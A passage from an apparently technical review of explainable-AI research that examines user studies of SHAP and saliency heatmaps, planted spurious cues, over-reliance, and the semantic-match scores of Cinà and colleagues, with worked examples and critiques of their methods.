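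The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem there. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues the exercise covered, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect and, without knowing why, decided it made sense. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

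In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they did not trust the charts blindly. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

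Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and 54.6% got it completely wrong. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. Participants also did better with the additive model than with SHAP, so some of the misunderstanding comes from the tool.

### A cue that nobody suspects

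Those data scientists could have found the jump at age 38 by studying a chart. With images, a shortcut may not appear in any explanation unless somebody already suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image from one age group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to that age group more than 85% of the time. They repeated this with stripes and blurred backgrounds in place of the tag, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in place of the hand X-rays.

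To discover the tag from a heatmap, a user has to choose an X-ray that contains it, ask for the explanation of the right age group, and recognise that the tag shouldn't matter. Someone who has never thought about tags may inspect only X-rays without them. Blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues took sound networks, which did not use the tag, and compared their heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. The similarity for dog photographs was 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 means identical.

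The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. SmoothGrad is a gradient heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the image, and influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

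| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no method was effective without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the flawed model. This is a little harsh, since all three kinds of explanation lowered the median for that model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the sound model stayed at 4. The explanations therefore reduced misplaced trust but left people undecided about a model they should have rejected.

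*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to score how well a method does this. Even with a high-scoring method, users would still have to notice the cue and realise that it is a problem.

### Reducing misplaced trust

Explanations can make people rely less on an AI, which is useful only when the AI is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps helped people anticipate more of an image classifier's mistakes. But in Bauer and colleagues' lending game, people who saw LIME bars gave the AI's prediction 27% less weight and made worse decisions.

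*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too readily and made significantly more errors. Training sessions could therefore show some of a model's failures early.

*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) reports that interrupting quick, intuitive judgements and making people think analytically can reduce over-reliance. For example, a hospital might require clinicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. But this might not reduce confirmation bias and could even strengthen it, since the property experts discounted conflicting SHAP values most when they were confident in their own view.

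Some design advice could also make the bias worse. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises work in which explanations count as credible when they fit general knowledge and the user's expectations. A designer who chose explanations on that basis would leave out the ones most likely to correct a false belief.

Xuan and colleagues' chatbot addresses the false sense of understanding more directly, by telling readers why a chart can't support their conclusion. Cinà and colleagues' method addresses confirmation bias by testing a stated hypothesis. The test would make the clinician examine fatty livers that the heatmaps miss and healthy livers that they highlight.

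## Measuring semantic match

The clinician who believes that a model detects fatty liver can test this belief if it is stated precisely enough to be disproved by a scan. Cinà and colleagues write a translation hypothesis θ in the form "if A, then B". Here the condition A could be "the scan shows a fatty liver", and the predicted explanation B could be "at least half of the attribution falls inside the outline of the liver". People or software must first outline the livers and identify the fatty ones. A computer can then check θ on thousands of scans.

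### Validity

The simplest score is validity, the share of the cases meeting A that also meet B:

validity(θ) = P(B | A)

Cinà and colleagues took this score from Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), who introduced it in *ExSum*, a framework for checking what people conclude from explanations of text models. They point out that people often decide how a model works after seeing one explanation, though nobody would call a classifier accurate after one correct prediction.

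Their example is a network that judges whether a sentence about a film is positive or negative. In one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" the highest value, 0.48, and gave "for" a value near zero. A reader might conclude that the model relies heavily on very positive words and ignores stop words such as "for" and "the". Zhou and colleagues turned the first conclusion into a precise claim, that any word more positive than "memorable" has a SHAP value between 0.48 and 1. This was true of 3.1% of such words. To make it true of 90%, they had to lower the bottom of the range to −0.01. The claim that stop words have values between −0.05 and 0.05 was true 64% of the time.

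Widening the range can raise validity, so ExSum also measures sharpness, which is one minus the probability that a random word's attribution falls in the range. Sharpness was 99.8% for the narrow range and 28.6% for the wide one, which contains the attributions of most words.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated analysts who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explanations and then generalise from them to rules. Rules based partly on prior beliefs, such as the belief that more positive words get higher attributions, had low validity overall. With ten explanations, the only kind of rule to exceed 80% validity was one fitted to the observed values for stop words.

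Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine better rules with the help of software. On new sentences the rules were 89.4% valid, but a random word's attribution would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time. They call this a crude understanding of the model. They also found, unexpectedly, that stop words tended to have slightly positive attributions. SHAP masks words to measure their effect, and masking stop words makes a sentence ungrammatical, which made the model's output more negative.

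ExSum's rules apply to single words. Cinà and colleagues extend validity to high-level features, such as an object in a photograph, but leave sharpness out of their tests. Their paper also incorrectly describes sharpness as the share of cases meeting B that also meet A.

That share would be worth reporting under a name other than "validity". Suppose 90 of 100 fatty livers meet B, and so do 90 of 100 healthy ones. Validity is then 0.9, although the heatmaps don't help distinguish fatty livers from healthy ones. The reverse share, P(A | B), is 90/180 = 0.5, which reveals the problem. The original two-question test covers both directions, but the latest version of the paper reports no reverse share for any experiment.

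### Coherence and discrimination

Validity depends on a sharp cut-off. Suppose B requires an attribution of at least 0.3. If half of the cases have an attribution of 0.29 and half have 0.31, validity is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if half have −0.9 and half have 0.9, although the model's behaviour is far less consistent in the second case. Cinà and colleagues therefore add two scores that use the distance between explanations.

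To calculate them, a researcher picks a reference case c that satisfies θ and measures how far every other explanation is from its explanation. For a table, the distance can be the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of SHAP values. For images, Cinà and colleagues add up the absolute attributions inside a box around the object and divide by the total for the whole image. If sᵢ is this share for image i, the distance is

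d(eᵢ, e_c) = |sᵢ − s_c|

An image with 10% of its attribution on the object is 0.3, or 30 percentage points, from one with 40%.

The score for coherence is the median distance:

MD(θ, e_c) = median of d(eᵢ, e_c)

A low value means that most explanations resemble the reference.

The score for discrimination is an AUC, the same statistic that Zech and colleagues used for the pneumonia networks. The researcher takes the cases that meet A, labels each one according to whether it meets B, and checks whether distance from the reference predicts the label. With n₁ cases that satisfy θ and n₀ that don't,

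AUC = (number of pairs in which the case that satisfies θ is closer) / (n₁ · n₀)

where each pair contains one case of each kind and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore the probability that a random case satisfying θ is closer to the reference than a random case that fails it. A perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### An example with six images

Suppose six images have 2, 4, 6, 12, 14 and 40% of their attribution on a target object, and θ is "at least 10% of the attribution is on the target". All six images satisfy A, and three of them (12, 14 and 40%) satisfy B, so validity is 0.5.

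If the 12% image is the reference, the distances are 10, 8, 6, 0, 2 and 28 points. The two middle values are 6 and 8, so the median distance is 7. The three images that satisfy θ have distances of 0, 2 and 28, and the three that don't have distances of 10, 8 and 6. Pairing each image that satisfies θ with each one that doesn't gives nine pairs. The image that satisfies θ is closer to the reference in six of them, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. The table gives the results for the other references, and for a second hypothesis that contradicts this one.

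| Hypothesis | Validity | Reference image | Median distance (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% on the target | 0.50 | 12% | 7 | 0.67 |
| At least 10% on the target | 0.50 | 14% | 9 | 0.67 |
| At least 10% on the target | 0.50 | 40% | 31 | 1.00 |
| Less than 5% on the target | 0.33 | 2% | 7 | 1.00 |
| Less than 5% on the target | 0.33 | 4% | 5 | 0.94 |

The results depend heavily on the choice of reference. The 40% image gives a perfect AUC but by far the worst median distance. Cinà and colleagues therefore use every case that satisfies θ as the reference in turn and show the spread of results. In a set this small, the results also depend on whether the reference counts as one of the cases. Leaving it out lowers the AUC for the 12% image from 0.67 to 0.5.

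The hypothesis "less than 5%" is true of only two images, but it has a higher average AUC and a lower median distance than "at least 10%". Researchers therefore can't use these two scores to determine which hypothesis describes the model better. They could use validity, but the paper reports only AUC and median distance for its experiments.

A high AUC is partly guaranteed by the definitions, because θ and the distance both use the share of attribution on the target. All images that satisfy "less than 5%" are within 5 points of one another, and an image with 10% or more is always further away, so the ranking always places it correctly. This would be true even if the heatmaps were random numbers. The AUC can show more when θ describes the inputs. For example, it could show that explanations close to the reference mostly come from photographs with a dog's tail, which the definitions don't guarantee.

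The median distance is also ambiguous, because the paper's formula takes the median over all cases but its histograms include only those that meet A. Suppose A is "the prediction is correct" and the model was wrong about the images with 2, 4 and 6%. With the 12% image as the reference, the median distance is 7 points over all six images and 2 points over the three that meet A. Validity is now 1, and the AUC is undefined because every case that meets A also meets B.

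### A table with a planted interaction

Cinà and colleagues started with artificial data so that they would know the right answer. Each row had two normally distributed numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a feature x₃ that was either 0 or 1. The outcome was positive when

x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂ > 0

A higher x₁ therefore makes a positive outcome more likely when x₃ is 1 and less likely when x₃ is 0. This interaction is a high-level feature because no single column contains it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the outcome with an AUC of 1.00. The hypothesis was that if x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0, the SHAP value of x₁ is positive.

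When Cinà and colleagues measured the distance between explanations using all three SHAP values, the AUC for semantic match was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20. But x₂ is irrelevant to the hypothesis, and two explanations could be far apart only because their SHAP values for x₂ differed. When the researchers left x₂ out, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. They concluded that there was a reasonable level of semantic match.

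Choosing a distance that fits θ is sound advice, but the improvement is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Removing a feature from a Euclidean distance can never increase the distance, so the median could not have risen.

It is also unclear what the AUCs measure. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, reports the same four figures for a different comparison, of rows where x₁ is negative and x₃ = 0 against all other rows. Under the later definition, the AUC should use only rows where x₁ is negative and x₃ = 0, and compare those where x₁ has a positive SHAP value with those where it doesn't. If a model has learned the interaction, x₁ should have a positive SHAP value in nearly all of these rows, which would leave few in the second group.

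The first version also used precision and recall to answer the two questions of the original test directly. Two explanations counted as similar if the distance between them was below a threshold. Precision was the share of similar explanations that came from rows with a negative x₁ and x₃ = 0, and recall was the share of those rows that had similar explanations.

| Features in the distance | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
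|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Cinà and colleagues switched to the AUC because these figures depend heavily on an arbitrary threshold. However, the last row shows that nearly half of the similar explanations came from rows outside the hypothesis, which the AUC of 0.92 does not show.

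A hand calculation suggests why. Suppose x₃ is 0 half of the time and SHAP explains the formula itself. SHAP then splits the joint contribution of x₁ and x₃ equally between them. Each gets +0.5 when x₁ = −1 and x₃ = 0, and also when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1. The explanation that seemed to mean "x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0" therefore also appears when neither is true, much as one heatmap served for both the husky and the flute. With tabular data, a reader could avoid this mistake by checking the values of x₁ and x₃ next to the bars.

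### Coloured shapes

The second experiment used MALeViC, a collection of computer-generated images with four to nine coloured shapes at random positions. Cinà and colleagues kept images of squares and rectangles that contained exactly one red shape. They trained a small convolutional network to decide whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others. It classified 91.5% of 200 test images correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

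A shape counts as big if its area exceeds

T = Max − k(Max − Min)

where Max and Min are the areas of the biggest and smallest shapes, and k varies randomly from image to image around 0.29. If the biggest shape has 1,000 pixels and the smallest 200, and k is 0.29, the threshold is 1,000 − 0.29 · 800 = 768 pixels.

Cinà and colleagues tested four hypotheses about the red shape:

- It gets at least 10% of the attribution.
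- It gets at least 10%, and the prediction is correct.
- It gets less than 5%, and the prediction is correct.
- It gets less than 5%, and the prediction is wrong.

All four had a high AUC, and the typical median distance was about 6 points. If most images are within a few points of an image in which the red shape gets less than 5% of the attribution, the red shape gets little of the attribution in most images.

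Cinà and colleagues then tried the red, biggest and smallest shapes together, with cut-offs of 30% and 15%. The AUCs were again high, though they varied a lot for the 30% cut-off, and the median distances were roughly 10 to 20 points. The three shapes together tended to get less than half of the attribution, even though only they determine the answer, so the researchers conclude that the model relies on spurious correlations. In the first version of the paper they wrote that the results strongly suggested this, and in the later version they wrote that the results proved it.

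I don't think it is proved. A model can't identify the biggest shape without comparing it with the others, so a sound model would have to use all of them. It might also use the background. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) points out that a model can recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

A low share also doesn't show that the model ignored the red shape. Suppose the shape covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, each with an attribution of 1, and every other pixel has 0.05. Each pixel in the shape has 20 times the attribution of a pixel outside it, but the shape's share of the total is only 100/(100 + 495), or 17%, because the small values add up over a large area. Cinà and colleagues don't compare the shares with the sizes of the shapes.

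Generated images would make a direct test easy. Researchers could move or recolour the shapes that shouldn't matter, leave the red, biggest and smallest shapes unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes.

### Photographs

Cinà and colleagues also ran a test on real images from VOC2006, a collection of 5,307 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around vehicles, animals and humans. They trained a network of the same design to tell whether a photograph contained a vehicle, and it reached 87.6% accuracy. Their hypotheses were like the first four for the coloured shapes, but with a range of cut-offs.

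The median distance was about 45 points for both "at least 90% of the attribution is on the target" and "less than 10%, and the prediction is correct". A photograph 45 points below a reference of 90 to 100% has a share of 45 to 55%, as does one 45 points above a reference of 0 to 10%. Both results therefore suggest that a typical photograph had about half of its attribution inside the boxes.

This is much more than the red shapes got, and Cinà and colleagues infer that the network concentrates on the objects, as it should. Their further claim that "the context plays no role" is too strong, because about half of the attribution lies outside the boxes. The comparison with the red shapes should also account for how much of each image the objects and shapes cover, because even a uniform heatmap would give half of its attribution to an object that fills half of the photograph.

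### A biased question-answering model

The most convincing experiment compares two models, one with a known bias. Both were trained on questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions paired with short texts that contain the answers. Ko and colleagues had shown that a model trained only on questions whose answers are in the same position in each text, such as the first sentence, learns to pick answers from that position. Following their approach, Cinà and colleagues trained one copy of the language model BERT on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence, and another on about the same number of questions with answers spread evenly over the text. The biased model did well on questions with answers in the first sentence and poorly on the ordinary test questions.

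BERT predicts where an answer starts and ends, so there are SHAP values for both. The researchers added up the attributions in each sentence, averaged the results for the start and the end, and calculated the first sentence's share of the total. They left out about 10% of the questions because of a bug in the SHAP software.

One hypothesis was that the first sentence gets at least z% of the attribution, with z ranging from 0 to 100. For the biased model, the median distance stayed small as z rose, reached its minimum at 50%, and then increased to 0.4. For the unbiased model, it increased with z and varied much more. A histogram of the shares explains the difference, since the first sentence consistently got more than half of the attribution in the biased model, but most often 10 to 20% in the unbiased one.

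Cinà and colleagues then looked at wrong answers to questions whose correct answer was in a later sentence. The biased model's explanations were again consistent, with about half of the attribution on the first sentence. When the correct answer was in the first sentence and the model found it, the two models gave similar results, as expected if the unbiased model uses the first sentence only when the question requires it.

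The AUC is harder to interpret here. For the biased model, it dropped at z = 50, close to the typical share. Many explanations fall near that cut-off, and one that just misses it at 49% is closer to a reference of 51% than one that satisfies it at 70%. The AUC can therefore be low where θ describes the model's usual behaviour most accurately.

The procedure distinguished the two models, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had created the bias. But the histogram alone would have shown the difference. The researchers also knew which sentence to test, whereas an analyst who did not suspect the first sentence would have had to try others. And "the first sentence" is a location, so nobody had to translate a pattern of attributions into a concept such as "fatty liver". The experiment is better evidence that SHAP values can reveal which part of a text a model relies on than that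 the scores can detect a wrong concept.

All four experiments used SHAP and assumed that it is reasonably faithful to the model. Cinà and colleagues found that results depended on how they worded the hypothesis, and that a more specific hypothesis did not always give clearer results.

### Overlap with human annotations

Other researchers compare heatmaps with parts of the input that people have marked as relevant. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, use three scores. If G is the set of features that people marked and S the set that the heatmap highlights,

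IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

where IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose people marked a dog of 400 pixels and the heatmap highlights 200 pixels, 150 of them on the dog. The IoU is 150/450 = 0.33, the ground truth coverage is 0.38 and the saliency coverage is 0.75. The model seems to use mainly part of the dog. With most methods, the researcher has to choose a cut-off for "highlighted", for example one standard deviation above the image's average.

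Boggust and colleagues sort cases into eight groups based on the scores and whether the prediction was correct. In the "sufficient context" group, for example, the prediction is correct but the heatmap overlaps little with the object. One photograph in this group shows a snowmobile that the model seems to have recognised by the rider's helmet.

They tested the groups with a dermatologist who had half an hour to assess a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. When the heatmaps highlighted the spots on the skin, the dermatologist began to trust the model. But in many images they highlighted surrounding skin or foreign objects that appeared only in pictures of benign spots, so the dermatologist decided to discard the model. Someone looking at a few random heatmaps might have missed how often they highlighted something other than the spot.

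The overlap scores didn't settle what the heatmaps meant, though. Some heatmaps covered both the spot and the skin around it. The dermatologist knew that cancer cells can spread beyond the visible edge and wondered whether the model was detecting changes that doctors can't see. If this generous translation hypothesis is right, such heatmaps should appear mainly where a biopsy finds cancer cells outside the spot, but the overlap scores show only that the heatmap extends past the edge.

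Another of their tools can show more directly that a user has misread a heatmap. The user marks part of a photograph, and the software finds the labels whose heatmaps fit that part best. When Boggust and colleagues marked an otterhound's head and body, the three best labels were all dog breeds, though none was "otterhound". They got dog breeds even when they marked only the snout. If "transverse flute" had also come up, the user would have had good reason to doubt that the heatmap stood for a dog.

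#### One number for two purposes

Arras and colleagues measure the same share of attribution as Cinà and colleagues and call it relevance mass accuracy, but they use it to judge the explanation method instead of the model. They can do this because they control what information the model needs to answer. Their generated images contain 3 to 10 objects on a plain background, and each comes with questions such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. Only one object matters for a simple question like this, so a good explanation of a correct answer should highlight that object.

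A low share can mean that the model ignored the object or that the heatmap is wrong. Arras and colleagues assume that the model uses the right object, so they treat a low share as an error in the heatmap. Cinà and colleagues assume that the heatmap is right and conclude that the model is at fault. Neither assumption is safe with ordinary photographs, because image classifiers are known to use the background and may, for example, fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

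Arras and colleagues also measure relevance rank accuracy, the share of the K highest attributions that fall on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. In the example of the red shape with 17% of the attribution, the rank accuracy is 1, since its 100 pixels have the 100 highest attributions. Reporting both numbers for the coloured shapes would have shown whether the network mostly ignored the red shape or whether weak attributions over the rest of the image had added up.

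The share also depends on how attributions are combined. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard way to combine a colour pixel's three attributions into one, so Arras and colleagues tried ten. Cinà and colleagues add absolute values, which counts a pixel that pushes the prediction towards "small" the same as one that pushes it towards "big".

Simpler scores can be even more misleading. The "pointing game" checks whether the brightest pixel in the saliency map is on the object. Arras and colleagues note that a method can score well by always pointing to the centre of the picture, because photographers tend to put the object there.

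### Searching for hypotheses automatically

A test of θ can only support or reject a hypothesis that someone has already thought of. Cinà and colleagues want to automate the search for hypotheses that match a model's explanations, and Zhou and colleagues suggest software that proposes candidate rules.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) starts with many simple models that each imitate a black box near one input, then automatically selects a few that together represent the black box's behaviour. It can select them for high coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one selected model has an error below a chosen limit. This leaves people fewer explanations to read, but they still have to work out what each one means because the software doesn't attach concepts to them.

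An automatic search would also find matches by luck. If software tried 1,000 false hypotheses and each had a 1% chance of passing, about ten would pass. A researcher could guard against this by retesting the ones that pass on new data. Zhou and colleagues, for example, wrote their film rules using 300 sentences and checked them on another 1,910.

The search would still need a list of concepts to try. If the list came from doctors, it would include "fatty liver" but probably not "grainy texture from one scanner". Both can fit the same heatmaps, so the software could report a good match for fatty liver and strengthen the clinician's false belief. Including scanner type, image noise and other technical details in the list would make this less likely.

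These scores also don't show what users believe. Cinà and colleagues wrote the hypotheses themselves and did not ask anyone how they interpreted the heatmaps. A hypothesis can therefore pass every test even if the model's users read its heatmaps differently. Baer and colleagues similarly ask whether better scores for the correctness of explanations, which researchers also compute without involving people, lead to better human understanding. Answering that requires an experiment with human participants.

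## Testing whether people can predict the model

Baer and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 people. They used four levels of explanation correctness and a task in which participants had to rely on the explanation. Earlier researchers who varied correctness had mostly compared right explanations with plainly wrong ones, on subjects such as birds or architecture, where people could spot mistakes themselves.

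### How accurate a heatmap has to be

The task used the wavy curves described earlier, with a peak for class A and a valley for class B. A program built each curve from a random walk of 200 points and added one peak or valley, 30 points wide, at a random place. The random walk had bumps of about the same size, so the added peak or valley didn't stand out. The axes had no labels, and peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere, so the position of the heatmap gave no clue to the class.

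Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by moving them sideways. At 100% correctness, a heatmap covered all 30 points of the peak or valley. At 70%, it covered 21 of those points and 9 points of the random walk next to them. The colours were equally smooth and strong at every level, so participants couldn't tell a good heatmap from a bad one by its appearance.

Each participant worked with one level. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and could see the heatmap throughout. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500. The table shows the results for the second 20 and how many people could name the rule afterwards.

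| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost 15 percentage points to a slight gain. This is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size between real attribution methods are plausible.

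Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But the results also fit a steady decline that stops when people are guessing. People's accuracy fell by about 7 points from 100% to 85% and by 8 points from 85% to 70%, which left it only 4 points above chance. The study could rule out a further drop of 10 points between 70% and 55%, but a drop that large would have put accuracy below chance.

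Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who had them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 cases correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

Only 12 of those 23 good predictors named the rule. Another 9 named a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put an abstract curve into words. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with A or B without working out a rule. Across all four levels, about one participant in nine described the highlighting but no feature of the curve underneath.

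People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although both groups' accuracy was close to chance. A developer who relied on a survey would have concluded that the worst heatmaps helped more than a third of users understand the AI.

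Baer and colleagues could set the correctness exactly because their experiment used no trained model or attribution method. Real attributions can go wrong in other ways, for example by spreading over many irrelevant places. The simulated AI also followed one simple rule and never made a mistake. Because every group saw heatmaps, the results don't show whether the 70% heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them.

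### Earlier prediction tests

Earlier forward simulation tests had given mixed results, and Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to correct several of their flaws in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Some of the earlier tests had shown people the explanation of the case they were predicting. With LIME, this gives away the answer, because the explanation includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Because the model was wrong on half of the test cases they chose, knowing the correct label didn't help people predict its output.

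Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do after some of the words or values changed. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

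Across both tests combined, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.25 points in predicting a model that estimated income from a table of personal data. For a model that classified film reviews, the gain was 1 point, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points. None of the other four methods, including one that combined LIME with the other three, clearly raised combined accuracy for either kind of data. However, a method that compares each input with a similar training example improved accuracy on counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points.

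These results are weak evidence for LIME. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so we would expect about one to reach statistical significance by chance. In addition, all participants saw the explanations in the second round, after they had already had some practice.

One of the failures shows how a list of word weights can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model gave a positive label to a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". Changing three words made the label negative. LIME had listed all three, but with weights below 0.04, next to a constant of 0.91 that didn't depend on any word. Nothing in the explanation indicated that changing these words could reverse the label, and only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

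The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions, though they couldn't rule out a small relationship.

Some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a design that reduces this problem by alternating training with testing. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) let people look back at the training examples during the test. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks with photographs and gave each person only one kind of heatmap, so that practice with one kind could not affect results with another.

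In the first task, a network classified photographs as huskies or wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by outline. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each task had three rounds with different photographs. In each round, participants studied five photographs with the network's classifications and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its classifications of seven new photographs without heatmaps. One group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph and had nothing to do with the network, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention. The table gives participants' accuracy in the third round.

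| Heatmap in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three tests, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

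Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. People can guess that the network uses snow when a heatmap highlights it, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show which property of the ears matters, and the two species have similar ears. Consistent with this explanation, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. But there were only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

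The methods with the best faithfulness scores were, if anything, less useful than the others. This seems to conflict with Baer and colleagues' finding that correctness matters, but Colin and colleagues compared methods whose heatmaps also differ in detail and complexity, and they estimated faithfulness by deleting pixels. Baer and colleagues changed only the heatmap's position, by a known amount. Both results can be true if large errors in a heatmap ruin its usefulness while smaller differences in faithfulness scores matter less than how easy the heatmap is to read.

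### Using the model's predictions

People who can predict a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The experiments didn't use an attribution method, but visible weights are about as clear an explanation as a model can have.

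In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they were no more likely to follow the model's predictions than people who used the eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing a large mistake. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their estimates stayed closer to this price than those of people who couldn't see the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. When they pointed out the unusual flats in the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where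 everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people judge if a network's label for a photograph is right. The 320 lay participants saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs with that label. A third of the photographs had tiny alterations designed to fool the network.

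On everyday photographs, participants judged 72.4% of labels correctly with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar photographs. On dog breeds, they judged 61.7% correctly with confidence alone, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 57.2% with similar photographs. They also did significantly worse on dogs with another heatmap method, extremal perturbation (56.7%), than with confidence alone. Heatmaps of dogs often marked a large part of the body without isolating a feature that distinguishes the breed.

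Nguyen and colleagues also calculated results for a realistic mix of unaltered everyday photographs. People with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score. But some of these heatmaps came from a program that marks the most noticeable object without using the network, and they helped about as much as the others. The gain is therefore poor evidence that people learned anything about the network.

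The heatmaps' overlap with boxes people had drawn around the objects correlated at best weakly (0.22 or less) with whether participants judged the label correctly. Participants often judged correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, because they could see the object themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient and integrated gradients after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. But these were two of the three methods that helped Colin and colleagues' participants with the leaves, perhaps because the methods can mark details as fine as veins.

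### The wider pattern

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people who saw the maps with people who didn't. Among these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. Each study counts equally, whatever its size or quality, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

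Results vary more with the task than with the attribution method. Saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't, as with the snow, but rarely helped people classify the images themselves. None of the studies that asked people to predict the AI's output found a benefit under all conditions.

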